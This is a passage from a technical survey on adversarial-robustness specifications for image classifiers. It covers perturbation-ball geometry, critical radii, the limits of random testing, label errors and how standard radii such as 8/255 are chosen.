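If an input has d values, the volume of a ball of radius ε is a constant times ε^d under each of the three norms. For example, the L∞ ball is a cube with sides of length 2ε, so its volume is (2ε)^d. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of colour photographs, have 32 × 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, so d = 3,072. Doubling the radius therefore multiplies the volume by 2^3072, or about 10^925. For an MNIST digit, which has 784 values, the factor is about 10^236.

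Raising the radius by 1 per cent multiplies the volume of the CIFAR-10 ball by about 19 trillion. Nearly all of the ball is therefore very close to its surface, and a proof at radius 0.099 leaves out almost the entire volume of the ball of radius 0.1. The extra volume may contain no violation, but a verifier still has to rule one out there, which is one reason proofs usually take more computation at larger radii.

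Image files store colour values as whole numbers, from 0 to 255 in an 8-bit image, so one can also count the attacks. If each value may move up or down by at most k levels, it has at most 2k + 1 possible settings, and the L∞ ball of radius k/255 around an image with d colour values contains at most (2k + 1)^d images. The count is lower if any value is within k levels of 0 or 255, because that value has fewer possible settings. In an all-black image, each value can only rise, so the ball contains (k + 1)^d images.

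| Levels of change, k | Radius on the 0-to-1 scale | Most images in a CIFAR-10 ball | Images around an all-black picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0039 | about 10^1466 | about 10^925 |
| 4 | 0.0157 | about 10^2931 | about 10^2147 |
| 8 | 0.0314 | about 10^3780 | about 10^2931 |

Going from four levels to eight multiplies the number of images in the ball by about 10^849. The ball's volume grows by a larger factor, about 10^925, because the width of each value's range doubles while the number of settings per value rises only from 9 to 17. Growth stops at k = 255, where the ball contains every possible image, about 10^7398 in total, and the property requires the classifier to return y for all of them.

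The set of stored images is finite, but 10^1466 is too many for any computer to test one by one. Verifiers instead treat each colour value as continuous and reason about whole regions of the ball. These regions cover every stored image but also include points between the stored levels, so a counterexample may have colour values that an 8-bit file can't hold.

### The norm matters as much as the number

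A radius is defined only relative to a norm. The two-input classifier from the previous section, with score g(x) = x₁ + 2x₂ − 1, shows how much the choice of norm matters. Its margin at the sample (0.5, 0.5) is 0.5. The critical radius under a given norm depends on the largest drop in g that a change of size ε can cause.

Under L∞ both inputs can fall by ε, which gave a drop of 3ε in g. Under L1 the sizes of the two changes can add up to at most ε. The largest drop is then 2ε, which comes from changing only x₂, the input with the larger weight. Under L2 the largest drop comes from moving the inputs in the direction opposite to the weights (1, 2), and it equals ε times the Euclidean length of the weights, √5. Godfrey and colleagues prove that, for a linear score with weights w, the critical radius under the Lp norm is the margin divided by the Lq norm of w, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. An L∞ limit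 on the change therefore pairs with the L1 norm of the weights, an L1 limit with the L∞ norm, and an L2 limit with the L2 norm.

| Norm for the change | Norm of the weights | Nearest boundary point | Critical radius | Lowest margin at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 3 | (1/3, 1/3) | 1/6 ≈ 0.167 | −0.1 |
| L2 | √5 ≈ 2.236 | (0.4, 0.3) | 0.224 | 0.053 |
| L1 | 2 | (0.5, 0.25) | 0.25 | 0.1 |

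At ε = 0.2 the same classifier and sample fail under L∞ and pass under the other two norms. The reverse can't happen at any radius, because the largest single change is never more than the Euclidean length, which is never more than the sum of the absolute changes. The L1 ball therefore lies inside the L2 ball of the same radius, which lies inside the L∞ ball. A proof under L∞ covers both of the others at the same radius, but a proof under L1 or L2 doesn't cover L∞.

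With two inputs the three balls are similar in size. The L2 ball, a disc, fills 79 per cent of the L∞ ball, a square, and the L1 ball, a diamond, fills half of it. In 3,072 dimensions the L2 ball fills about one part in 10^4390 of the L∞ ball. If every colour value in a stored CIFAR-10 image may change by up to one level, the ball has up to 10^1466 members. If the total change over the whole image may be at most one level, the ball has at most 6,145 members, made up of the original and two altered versions for each of the 3,072 values.

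Comparing results under different norms requires converting the radii. If all d values change by ε, the Euclidean (L2) size of the change is ε√d. For CIFAR-10 and ε = 8/255, a common choice, this is about 1.74, and the sum of the changes is about 96. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, warn that results derived for a fixed L2 size should be applied with care when the L∞ size is fixed instead, because the L2 size then grows with √d.

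A proof under L2 at radius 1.74 would cover the whole L∞ ball of radius 8/255, as well as many changes outside it. For example, turning one black pixel white changes three colour values by 1 each. This is a Euclidean change of √3 ≈ 1.73, which is within the L2 radius but exceeds the L∞ limit more than thirtyfold. A proof under L2 at radius 0.5 covers the L∞ ball only up to a radius of about 0.009, or 2.3 grey levels.

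### Why a small radius can be enough

Whether a ball contains an adversarial example depends on how far the classifier's scores can move within it, which these counts don't measure. A classifier that returns 7 for every image, for example, is robust around a 7 at any radius, however many images the ball holds.

For a linear score under L∞, the attacker moves every input value by ε in whichever direction lowers the score. These effects add up, so the total drop is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Godfrey and colleagues trace this argument to *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2015), by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues. The sum has one term per input value, so if the typical weight stays the same size, the worst drop grows in proportion to the number of values, even though no single value changes by more than ε.

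Suppose every weight has absolute value 0.01 and the margin is 1. The critical radius is 1/(0.01d), which is about 0.13 for an MNIST-sized input and 0.033, or about eight grey levels, for a CIFAR-10-sized one. ImageNet photographs are usually given to networks as 224 × 224 colour images, which have 150,528 values, so the critical radius is 0.0007, less than a fifth of one grey level.

The effect in this example depends mostly on the assumption about the weights. If training made the weights smaller as the number of inputs grew, the effect would be weaker, and with weights proportional to 1/d it would disappear. Experiments are therefore needed to tell whether real networks become easier to attack at higher resolution.

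*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the same pictures at four resolutions, from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels. The three collections were photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and computer-generated images that the network had to match to the program that made them. For each collection, the researchers trained 64 networks, covering four designs, four forms of training or defence, and the four resolutions. They measured the mean squared change per value at which an attack succeeded on 90 per cent of the images the network had classified correctly.

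They report that the change needed fell consistently as resolution rose. One network for the seed photographs, trained on adversarial examples, needed a mean squared change of 0.000667 at 64 × 64 and 0.0000219 at 400 × 400. Taking square roots gives typical changes of 6.6 and 1.2 grey levels, respectively.

However, whether attacks become easier at higher resolution depends on how the change is measured. The L2 size of the whole change is the square root of the mean squared change multiplied by the number of values, d. For this network it was about 2.9 at the lowest resolution and 3.2 at the highest. For another network with the same kind of training, it rose from about 1.7 to 4.6. Higher resolution therefore made a limit on the change to each value much harder to withstand, but not a fixed L2 radius. A linear score would behave much like the first network if the L2 size of its weights stayed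 constant. The change needed per value would then be proportional to 1/√d and fall by a factor of 6.25 between these resolutions, close to the factor of about 5.5 measured for the first network.

Some theorists have argued that high dimension makes small adversarial changes unavoidable for any classifier. Their proofs assume that each class of images is spread fairly evenly across the space of possible inputs. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the size of a box that encloses all images of a class and found that its share of the space shrinks at least exponentially as resolution rises. At the values they found, the best-known bound guarantees nothing. The estimates are rough, because the team expanded a modest number of original pictures with flips, crops and other alterations to get enough data. Even so, they remove the support for the claim that adversarial changes are unavoidable,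 though they don't show that a robust classifier exists. The experiments establish only that current networks have small critical radii per value, and the paper leaves open whether this is due to the geometry, the data or the network design.

In the same experiments, attackers needed only slightly more distortion to force a chosen wrong class than to cause any error, and the gap narrowed as resolution rose. For these networks, then, the safe radii for the different wrong classes tend to be close together.

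### How many values an attacker must control

The L∞ ball lets an attacker change every value at once. A real attacker may control only some of them, such as one sensor out of several. Godfrey and colleagues measured how much this restriction weakens attacks. They took an ImageNet classifier and 10,000 validation images, chose a random subset of each image's 150,528 values, and used PGD to change only those. They varied the radius and the subset size.

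The success rate fell substantially only when the attacker controlled less than about 10 per cent of the values. Reducing the share of values controlled had almost exactly the same effect as reducing the radius. Under L∞, success depended on the radius multiplied by the share, so an attacker with a tenth of the values and a radius of 0.1 did about as well as one with all of them and a radius of 0.01. Under L2, success depended on the radius multiplied by the square root of the share, so limiting the attacker to a tenth of the values had the same effect as cutting the radius to about a third. The pattern was the same on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

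The linear model predicts both rules. Under L∞ the worst drop is ε times the sum of the absolute weights that the attacker can use, and a random tenth of the weights has on average a tenth of the total. Under L2 the worst drop is ε times the square root of the sum of the squared weights, so it scales with the square root of the share of weights that the attacker can use. The rule worked less well under L1, where the worst drop depends on the single largest weight. A random subset either contains that weight or it doesn't, so the average drop predicts little about any one subset.

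The experiment supports only limited conclusions about a particular attacker, for two reasons. It used random subsets, and Godfrey and colleagues note that choosing the values carefully is likely to work better. It also counted images that the classifier had already got wrong as successes, so with a classifier accuracy of about 73 per cent, the success rate started at roughly 27 per cent with no attack. The results still support the linear explanation, because deep networks closely followed a formula that comes from adding up weights.

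### Why random sampling misses the failures

Testing many random points in a ball can miss the adversarial examples it contains. Casadio and colleagues found that 100 per cent of random points satisfied standard robustness and over 98 per cent satisfied strong classification robustness, results they call deceptively high. When a verifier checked the baseline networks over the whole ball, none of the properties held for more than 1.5 per cent of the images.

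The linear example with 3,072 weights of 0.01 shows how both results can be true. At the critical radius, the worst change lowers the score by 1. If the attacker picks the direction of each change at random, most of the contributions cancel, and the score typically shifts by about 0.018. Doubling the radius doubles this typical shift, which is still far below 1. By a standard bound on sums of random terms, a random point in the doubled ball has a chance below 10^−166 of changing the class, although an attacker who knows the weights succeeds every time.

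Sutton and colleagues prove a similar result for L2 balls. Let a sample lie at distance ε from a flat decision boundary, and draw a random point from the ball of radius δ around it, where δ is at least ε. The probability that the point lies on the wrong side is at most

½ · (1 − ε²/δ²)^(d/2)

The probability falls exponentially as the number of dimensions, d, grows. For d = 3,072 and a ball with twice the critical radius, it is below 10^−191. With ten times the critical radius, it is still at most about one in ten million.

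They also measured the effect on real networks by splitting CIFAR-10 into two-class problems, such as aeroplanes against cats, and training a network for each. A gradient-based attack fooled these networks on about 90 per cent of test images. They then tried 2,000 random changes to each vulnerable image, with sizes up to a multiple of the smallest adversarial change they had found. The figures below are the percentages of vulnerable images for which at least one random change caused an error, given as medians over the two-class problems.

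| Limit on the random change | CIFAR-10 | Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times the adversarial change | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| 5 times | 2.57 | 13.35 | 5.1 |
| 10 times | 40.57 | 57.43 | 36.07 |

ImageNet classifiers take about fifty times as many input values as CIFAR-10 classifiers. For two of them, random changes up to ten times the adversarial size succeeded on only 2.5 and 1.4 per cent of vulnerable images. This fits the theory, which predicts that random failures become rarer as the number of dimensions grows.

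However, the CIFAR-10 rates are much higher than the formula predicts. At ten times the critical radius, the formula gives each try a one in ten million chance of success, so 2,000 tries should almost never succeed, but they succeeded for 41 per cent of the images. Either the boundaries of real networks curve towards the images, or the attack did not find the nearest adversarial example and the true critical radii were smaller. Both explanations are plausible, but neither would make random testing reliable at the radius of interest. Even at twice the adversarial distance, where every ball contains a known failure, 2,000 samples found no failure for more than 99 per cent of the images.

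Training on random changes is also a poor defence against attacks. Sutton and colleagues added large random noise to training images and found that it barely reduced vulnerability and considerably lowered accuracy. Casadio and colleagues found that networks trained on randomly altered copies of images withstood attacks less well than their baseline networks.

### Critical radii in real networks

A fixed radius gives only a yes or no for each image. Bosman and colleagues estimated each image's critical radius for 12 MNIST networks that appear often in research on verification. All 12 were trained normally, without adversarial examples. They took the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images, leaving out those that a network misclassified. They searched 200 radii in the L∞ norm, from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002, and recorded the largest radius at which the verifier proved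 the property for each image.

The recorded critical radius is a lower bound. If the verifier proves robustness at 0.003 and finds an adversarial example at 0.005, the true critical radius lies between them, and the recorded value is 0.003. In 61 of 2,301 cases, the verifier ran out of time or memory at a radius where a result would have narrowed this range, so the gap is wider. The other values are accurate to within one step.

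The critical radii of a single network varied widely from image to image. For 11 of the 12 networks, a statistical test did not reject the hypothesis that the radii are log-normally distributed, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. Most values in such a distribution cluster near the low end, and a few are much larger. A team using a less exact method on other networks had reported ordinary bell curves for some of them. The evidence for the log-normal shape is moderate, because with about 100 images per network the test detects a poor fit only if the observed and predicted cumulative shares differ by around 14 percentage points somewhere. The shape also seems to depend on training, since the radii of most networks trained on adversarial examples did not follow it.

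Bosman and colleagues found no significant difference between the distributions for training and test images. This helps in estimating how a network will behave on new images of the same kind, but the samples were again small, so the statistical test could have missed moderate differences.

The critical radius depends on the network as well as the image, so the order of images by critical radius differs between networks. The rank correlation between pairs of networks, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, averaged 0.55 on training images and ranged from 0.18 to 0.82. On test images it averaged 0.39, and the lowest value was 0.13. An image that is easy to attack in one network can therefore need a much larger change in another. The adversarial examples also differed, and networks often gave different wrong classes for the same original image.

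Which of two networks counts as more robust can also depend on the radius chosen for the specification. At ε = 0.012, a radius common in earlier research, one of the 12 networks was robust on 100 per cent of the training images that it classified correctly, and another on 93 per cent. At ε = 0.04, the first had fallen to 49 per cent and the second to 66 per cent. Because the sets of attacks are nested, a network's share can't rise as ε grows, but different networks' shares can fall at different rates.

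## The human label and the choice of radius

The label form requires class y at every point of the ball, but the person who assigned y looked only at the centre. The specification therefore assumes that y is correct for the sample and stays correct everywhere within ε. The first assumption is false for a small share of samples in standard test sets. Whether the second holds depends on the radius, and studies with human judges have found it false for some samples at radii that researchers commonly use.

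### When the label at the centre is wrong

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten widely used datasets. They used a trained model's predictions to flag items whose labels looked doubtful, then showed flagged items to workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Five workers independently said whether each item matched the given label, the model's preferred label, both or neither. The given label counted as an error if fewer than three of the five accepted it.

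The table shows their results for three image collections. ImageNet's test labels are not public, so researchers commonly test on its validation images instead.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 10,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Labels flagged by the model | 100 | 275 | 5,440 |
| Errors confirmed by workers | 15 (0.15%) | 54 (0.54%) | 2,916 (5.83%) |
| Majority chose the model's label instead | 10 | 18 | 1,428 |
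| Majority saw both labels | – | 0 | 597 |
| Majority saw neither label | 3 | 4 | 293 |
| No majority | 2 | 32 | 598 |

The true error rates could be higher, because the workers saw only flagged images. But Northcutt and colleagues note that the corrected label was occasionally wrong even when all five workers agreed on it. Many of the confirmed errors are also disputed labels rather than clear mistakes. For most of the 54 CIFAR-10 images, for example, the workers did not agree on any answer.

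Suppose a test image shows a 5 but is labelled 3. If a verifier proves the label form for this sample, the proof validly establishes that the network classifies every image in the ball as a 3. The network is then wrong at the centre, and throughout the ball if the changes are too small to alter the digit. A network that correctly classifies the test image as a 5 fails the label form at every radius, but can still satisfy the stability form, which does not use the label.

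Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, found an image with more than one label in SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. No classifier can satisfy the label form for two identical images with different labels, even at radius zero.

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, label errors are too rare to matter much. A classifier that agreed with the workers on every image with a clear correction would be marked wrong on 10 of the 10,000 test images in MNIST and 18 of the 10,000 in CIFAR-10. On ImageNet it would be marked wrong on 1,428 of 50,000, or 2.9 per cent, which is enough to hide a real difference between two good networks. Northcutt and colleagues also found that larger networks tended to reproduce the original wrong labels more often than smaller ones, and did worse on the corrected labels. Correcting the labels did not change the ranking of networks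 on the full test sets, but they calculate that on ImageNet a small network, ResNet-18, would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if the share of mislabelled images rose by 6 per cent. They measured ordinary accuracy, so how much label errors affect robust accuracy is unknown.

### When the true class changes inside the ball

A human label can be right for the test sample at the centre of the ball and wrong for other points in it. The label form requires a classifier to return that label throughout the ball, so, as with the pairs of bits in the earlier example, no classifier can both satisfy the specification and agree with people at those points.

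Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues showed in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) that such inputs exist on MNIST at L∞ radii of 0.3 and 0.4. For each test image, their program searched slightly rotated and shifted training images of other digits for the closest match, then used that match to alter the test image within the radius. One researcher also altered digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit.

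Forty human judges then classified 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70 per cent of the judges agreed on a label different from the original.

| Images | Share that people assigned to a new class |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0% |
| Radius 0.3, altered by program | 21% |
| Radius 0.3, altered by hand | 26% |
| Radius 0.4, altered by program | 37% |
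| Radius 0.4, altered by hand | 88% |

The changes occur because the radii are large enough for an attacker to redraw parts of a digit. At a radius of 0.4, an attacker can dim a white stroke from 1 to 0.6 and brighten the black background from 0 to 0.4, so that an old stroke is only 0.2 brighter than a new one. Careless reading does not explain the changes, since all the judges agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits and more than 90 per cent agreed on each of the other two.

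Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network that other researchers had proved to satisfy the label form at radius 0.4 on at least 87 per cent of MNIST test images. On the 100 images altered by program, the network returned the original label 96 per cent of the time, roughly as expected from the proof, but it agreed with the human judges only 63 per cent of the time. On the 50 images altered by hand, it agreed with them 12 per cent of the time. The proof is mathematically correct, but 87 per cent overstates how often the network gives the right answer under attack.

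Networks trained to be robust agreed with people less often on these images than an ordinary network did. Among images that people had moved to a new class at radius 0.3, the ordinary network agreed with people on 33 per cent, and a network trained against attacks of that size agreed on none. The comparison involves only a few dozen images, but agreement with people also fell as the training radius rose in a series of networks the team trained at radii from 0 to 0.4.

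Such networks can still score well on the test set because MNIST digits are centred, straightened and cleaned, which makes some features that people would not use predictive. For example, the number of pixels above half brightness is a fairly good sign of an 8 in this dataset, and it remains so when pixel values change by 0.4. Training on rotated and shifted digits reduced the problem, but networks trained at large radii still agreed with people less often than the ordinary network did.

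An ideal measure of distance might solve this problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as solving the classification task. Under such a measure, every picture of a cat would be closer to every other picture of a cat than to any picture of something else. Anyone who had it could keep one labelled picture of each class and give every new picture the class of the nearest one. The obstacle to constructing it is therefore the same one that prevents engineers from writing a formula for "cat".

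Norms are a poor guide to whether a change alters the human label. In one example, a change of Euclidean size 19 replaces a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size is imperceptible. A Euclidean radius large enough to include the noise also includes the pineapple image, which has a different human label.

### Class changes at the standard CIFAR-10 radius

MNIST radii of 0.3 and 0.4 are unusually large, so the problem could be confined to them. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, looked for it at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. They trained a network that correctly labelled 73.71 per cent of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, the best result at the time. They then showed the attacked versions of the other 2,629 images to three members of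 the research team and to GPT-4.

An image counted as valid if at least two of the four people gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule 727 images were invalid, which is 28 per cent of the network's failures and 7.3 per cent of the test set. For 39 per cent of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. The rest showed no clear object.

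On average, the people correctly labelled about 64 per cent of the attacked images that the network got wrong. If they had also correctly labelled the 7,371 images that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46 per cent. Extrapolating from many training runs, Bartoldson and colleagues predict that larger networks and more data would raise robust accuracy to only about 90 per cent. The two figures are consistent with the explanation that robust accuracy is limited by attacks that change an image's class, but rough estimates can also agree by chance.

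The human study is weak evidence for the exact share of invalid images. It had only three judges, all of them the researchers themselves, and CIFAR-10 images are so small that the judges misread some of the unaltered versions. Even so, each judge's accuracy was at least 21 per cent lower on the attacked images than on the same images before the attack, so the attack removed or changed what people could see.

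The ball contains the same class-changing images whichever network is attacked. An attack on a weak network rarely has to reach them, because it finds easier failures first. As networks improve, these images are likely to make up a growing share of the remaining failures, so the specification will increasingly penalise answers that people would accept.

### Violations that an expert would not count

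Perturbations within a much smaller radius hardly change the image, but a violation can still be harmless if the sample was already ambiguous, like the unclear 7 in the comparison by Casadio and colleagues. An expert might accept either label for such an image.

In the 2025 workshop paper *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues measured how often this happens. They let an expert assign each image a set of acceptable labels. A counterexample x is a "false positive" if the network's label f(x) is in the set for x, and a genuine violation otherwise.

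They could not ask a person about thousands of images, so they replaced the expert with an ensemble of other neural networks. For MNIST they used nine networks and accepted any label that at least three of them gave. For CIFAR-10 they used thirteen networks and required four. If no label had enough votes, they lowered the threshold.

They ran the verifier αβ-CROWN on three networks for each dataset, with 1,000 randomly chosen images and L∞ radii of 0.03 and 0.05 for MNIST and 0.03 for CIFAR-10. They report that 6.9 per cent of the counterexamples for MNIST and 1.95 per cent for CIFAR-10 were false positives. Those percentages match only the first network in each group, at radius 0.03. Across all their counts, the shares are 5.7 per cent (190 of 3,320) for MNIST and 3.4 per cent (75 of 2,231) for CIFAR-10.

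A manual check of the first network in each group showed that the ensemble was a poor substitute for a person. On MNIST, 13 of the 48 counterexamples that the ensemble had called false were genuine, and 44 of the 647 that it had called genuine were false. By these counts, 79 of the 695 counterexamples were false, and the ensemble had missed more than half of these. That is 11.4 per cent, although the paper gives 12.86 per cent. On CIFAR-10, the share that were false was 5.7 per cent after manual correction.

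Afzal and colleagues also propose a weaker specification, in which the network may return any label that the ensemble gives to the original image:

∀x: ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε ⇒ f(x) ∈ E(x̂)

Here E(x̂) is the ensemble's set of labels for the sample, and the network's answer at x̂ must also be in that set. For the MNIST network checked by hand, the share of false positives fell to 3.2 per cent. Across all the MNIST runs, the number of proofs rose by 7 per cent, from 1,572 to 1,682.

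The weaker specification also has drawbacks. If the ensemble gives a sample the labels 4 and 9, the specification lets the network output either label anywhere in the ball, even at a point that clearly shows a 4. It also replaces the human label with labels from other networks, which may make the same mistakes as the network under test. Having people choose the set of labels would avoid the second problem but take much more work.

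The assumption that small changes preserve the label is even weaker when the input has few values. *Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Control Systems* (Liu, 2023) describes a network that uses a person's movements to predict what they intend to do, such as reach for something or assemble a part. Changing a single input value can turn one movement into another. Training on altered movements that kept their original labels reduced validation accuracy from 81.6 per cent with ordinary training to 58.5 per cent. A method in which people checked the labels reached 92.0 per cent, but it also enlarged the training data step by step, so the checks may not explain the whole gain.

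### Where the usual radii come from

*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022) points out that a radius can be too small or too large. If it is negligibly small, a proof may give little information about how robust the network is. If it is too large, the altered input may differ so much from the original that a different output is reasonable. Most researchers avoid the problem by reusing a radius from earlier work.

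| Images | L∞ radius | Grey levels | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 76.5 | a robust network from 2017, which Tramèr and colleagues tested |
| MNIST | 0.1 | 25.5 | typical value according to Yang and colleagues |
| MNIST | 0.03 and 0.05 | 7.7 and 12.8 | Afzal and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255, about 0.031 | 8 | Yang and colleagues; Bartoldson and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 7.7 | Afzal and colleagues |
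| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 1.3 | typical value according to Yang and colleagues |

Tramèr and colleagues credit the network trained at 0.3 to Aleksander Madry and colleagues, whose 2017 work made training against PGD attacks a standard defence. A radius of 8/255 was still standard for CIFAR-10 in 2024, when RobustBench, a public ranking of robust networks, used it. A common radius for the full ImageNet is 4/255. Restricted ImageNet, in the table, contains only some of its classes.

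Verification research often uses smaller radii for MNIST. Afzal and colleagues took theirs from VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, and Cordeiro and colleagues set ε to 0.01 in an example from the same year. Researchers use smaller radii partly because ordinary networks are harder to prove robust at larger ones. αβ-CROWN proved an ordinary two-layer MNIST network robust for 294 of 993 images at radius 0.03 but only 96 at 0.05. For a six-layer network, the number of images on which it ran out of time rose from 125 to 231 out of 840. At 0.3, these networks would have even fewer true properties to prove, so the benchmark would be a poor test of a verifier's ability to find proofs.

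The large MNIST radius also seems to reflect what training can achieve. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues described MNIST as the only image dataset on which networks had become robust at non-negligible radii. A radius can therefore become standard because it separates good networks from bad ones, even if nobody has checked that people's answers stay the same throughout the ball.

### The ceiling set by the distance between classes

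Labelled samples set an upper limit on the radius, because two balls with different labels must not overlap. Suppose x̂₁ and x̂₂ have different labels and some input x lies within ε of both. The label form then requires f(x) to equal both labels, which is impossible. By the triangle inequality, such an x can exist only if

‖x̂₁ − x̂₂‖ ≤ ‖x̂₁ − x‖ + ‖x − x̂₂‖ ≤ 2ε

If two samples with different labels are more than 2ε apart, their balls do not overlap. If they are 2ε apart or less, the point halfway between them lies in both balls, so no classifier can satisfy the label form for both samples. For images with values between 0 and 1, this happens by the time ε reaches 0.5, because no value is more than 0.5 from the middle of the scale and every ball therefore contains the same uniformly grey image.

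In four datasets, Yang and colleagues measured the L∞ distance from every training image and every test image to the nearest training image with a different label. For each dataset, the table gives the smallest distance from a training image, the smallest from a test image, and half the smaller of the two, which is the ceiling on ε. The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a few duplicates and very noisy images.

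| Dataset | Typical ε | Training to training | Test to training | Ceiling on ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

All the typical radii are below the ceiling. Yang and colleagues use this to argue that accuracy and robustness need not conflict, and they describe a classifier that achieves both when the classes are more than 2ε apart. It returns the class nearest to the input. An input within ε of a sample labelled y is at most ε from class y. Every other class is more than 2ε from the sample and so more than ε from the input, so the classifier returns y throughout the ball, as the label form requires.

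The specification can be consistent and still require wrong labels. Suppose each input is a single number whose true class is 0 below 0.5 and 1 from 0.5 upwards. Let the labelled samples be 0.2, in class 0, and 0.55, in class 1. They are 0.35 apart, so balls of radius 0.15 around them do not overlap. But the second ball runs from 0.40 to 0.70, and the label form requires class 1 throughout it, even though inputs below 0.5 belong to class 0. This happens because the sample at 0.55 is less than 0.15 from the true boundary.

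The MNIST results show the same thing with real images. The ceiling for the training images is 0.369, so a radius of 0.3 creates no conflict between them. But people read a different digit in 21 to 26 per cent of the images that Tramèr's team altered at that radius. A radius of 0.4 exceeds the ceiling, so the balls around at least two training images with different labels overlap.

Unseen inputs can also bring the classes closer together. As a dataset grows, the smallest distance between differently labelled samples can only fall or stay the same. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only samples, whereas their theorem concerns every image the data source could produce, so the measurements do not guarantee perfect accuracy and robustness on new images. They reply that very close pairs must be rare, because otherwise some would have appeared in the test sets. This is a good reason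 to expect few conflicts among ordinary photographs, but it gives little reason to expect few among altered images, which an attacker constructs and which might not appear in a dataset of any size.

Downing and Bultan, in *Black-Box Multi-Robustness Testing for Neural Networks*, use overlaps between balls to decide which failures to report. Their program samples points on the surfaces of L2 balls around many labelled inputs. If a point lies within the radius of two inputs with different labels, the program treats its correct class as uncertain and does not report a failure there. This removes contradictions, but not false violations where the balls don't overlap. In the example with single numbers, a classifier that correctly returns 0 at 0.45 would still count as faulty. The rule can also hide genuine errors. If a network answers "frog" where the balls around a cat image and a dog image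 overlap, it is wrong whichever label is right, but the program discards the case.

### One radius for every sample

A single radius has practical advantages. It fixes in advance how much an attacker can change an image, for example by up to eight levels in every colour value. Researchers can then test different networks against the same set of attacks and compare the results, at least for that radius. They also can't choose smaller balls around the samples where their own network is weak. Katz and colleagues add that using the same value everywhere reduces manual work.

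They nevertheless regard the need to choose a radius for each point as a main drawback of local robustness. A point deep inside a region that should have one label ought to be very robust, but a tiny radius may be acceptable near the border between two labels. A single fixed radius is therefore too small for the first kind of point or too large for the second. Bisection can find each point's critical radius, but this only measures how robust the network already is. If researchers used the result as the required radius, every correctly classified sample would pass.

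Katz and colleagues prefer to keep the radius fixed and change what the specification requires of the output. They use a form of standard robustness that sets a tolerance on the change in each class score. They tested five inputs to an ACAS Xu aircraft network at radius 0.018. The property held for three inputs with a tolerance of 0.01, for four with 0.02, and for all five with 0.03. Whoever writes the specification still has to choose the tolerance, and in this test the choice changed the verdict for two of the five inputs.

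An ideal radius for each sample would be just below the distance to the nearest input that people would put in another class. Tramèr and colleagues define this distance but cannot compute it because it depends on human judgement. A radius of half the distance to the nearest sample with a different label is easy to compute and prevents balls with different labels from overlapping. But the ball may still cross the true boundary, as in the example with single numbers.

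### Regions with a separate limit for each value

An L∞ ball lets every input value change by up to the same amount. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, in *Maximal Robust Neural Network Specifications via Oracle-guided Numerical Optimization*, replace it with a box that has its own lower and upper limit for each value. Around a given sample, their system, MaRVeL, tries to find the largest such box in which the network's answer stays the same.

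MaRVeL starts with a box that contains only the sample and repeatedly enlarges it. After each step, a verifier checks the box and returns the points where the margin is lowest. MaRVeL uses the slope of the margin at these points to decide which limits to move next. If the box contains a counterexample, MaRVeL goes back to the last box that passed and restricts further growth in that direction.

For the linear classifier from earlier sections, with score x₁ + 2x₂ − 1, the largest robust L∞ ball around the sample (0.5, 0.5) is a square with sides of just under 1/3. The classifier also returns class 1 everywhere in the box where x₁ runs from 0.02 to 1 and x₂ from 0.5 to 1, which has more than four times the area of the square. But the box excludes any decrease in x₂, including small ones that the square covers, so a larger region doesn't always give a stronger guarantee.

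On a dataset with two input values, the average diameter of MaRVeL's boxes was 93 per cent of the best possible, compared with at most 26 per cent for earlier methods. On image and malware datasets, its boxes were on average 5.1 times as wide as those of earlier methods, but took 19.9 times as long to compute. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen report that the boxes also show aspects of a network's robustness that uniform balls do not.

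However, MaRVeL derives the limits from the network's own decision boundaries, not from human labels. A classifier that returns 7 for every image would get a box containing every possible image. The boxes are therefore useful for describing how a network behaves, but as a requirement they have the same weakness as a radius found by bisection. To state what a network should do, someone would have to choose the limits independently of the network, for instance by allowing larger changes in the background than on the object.

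### Limits based on human performance

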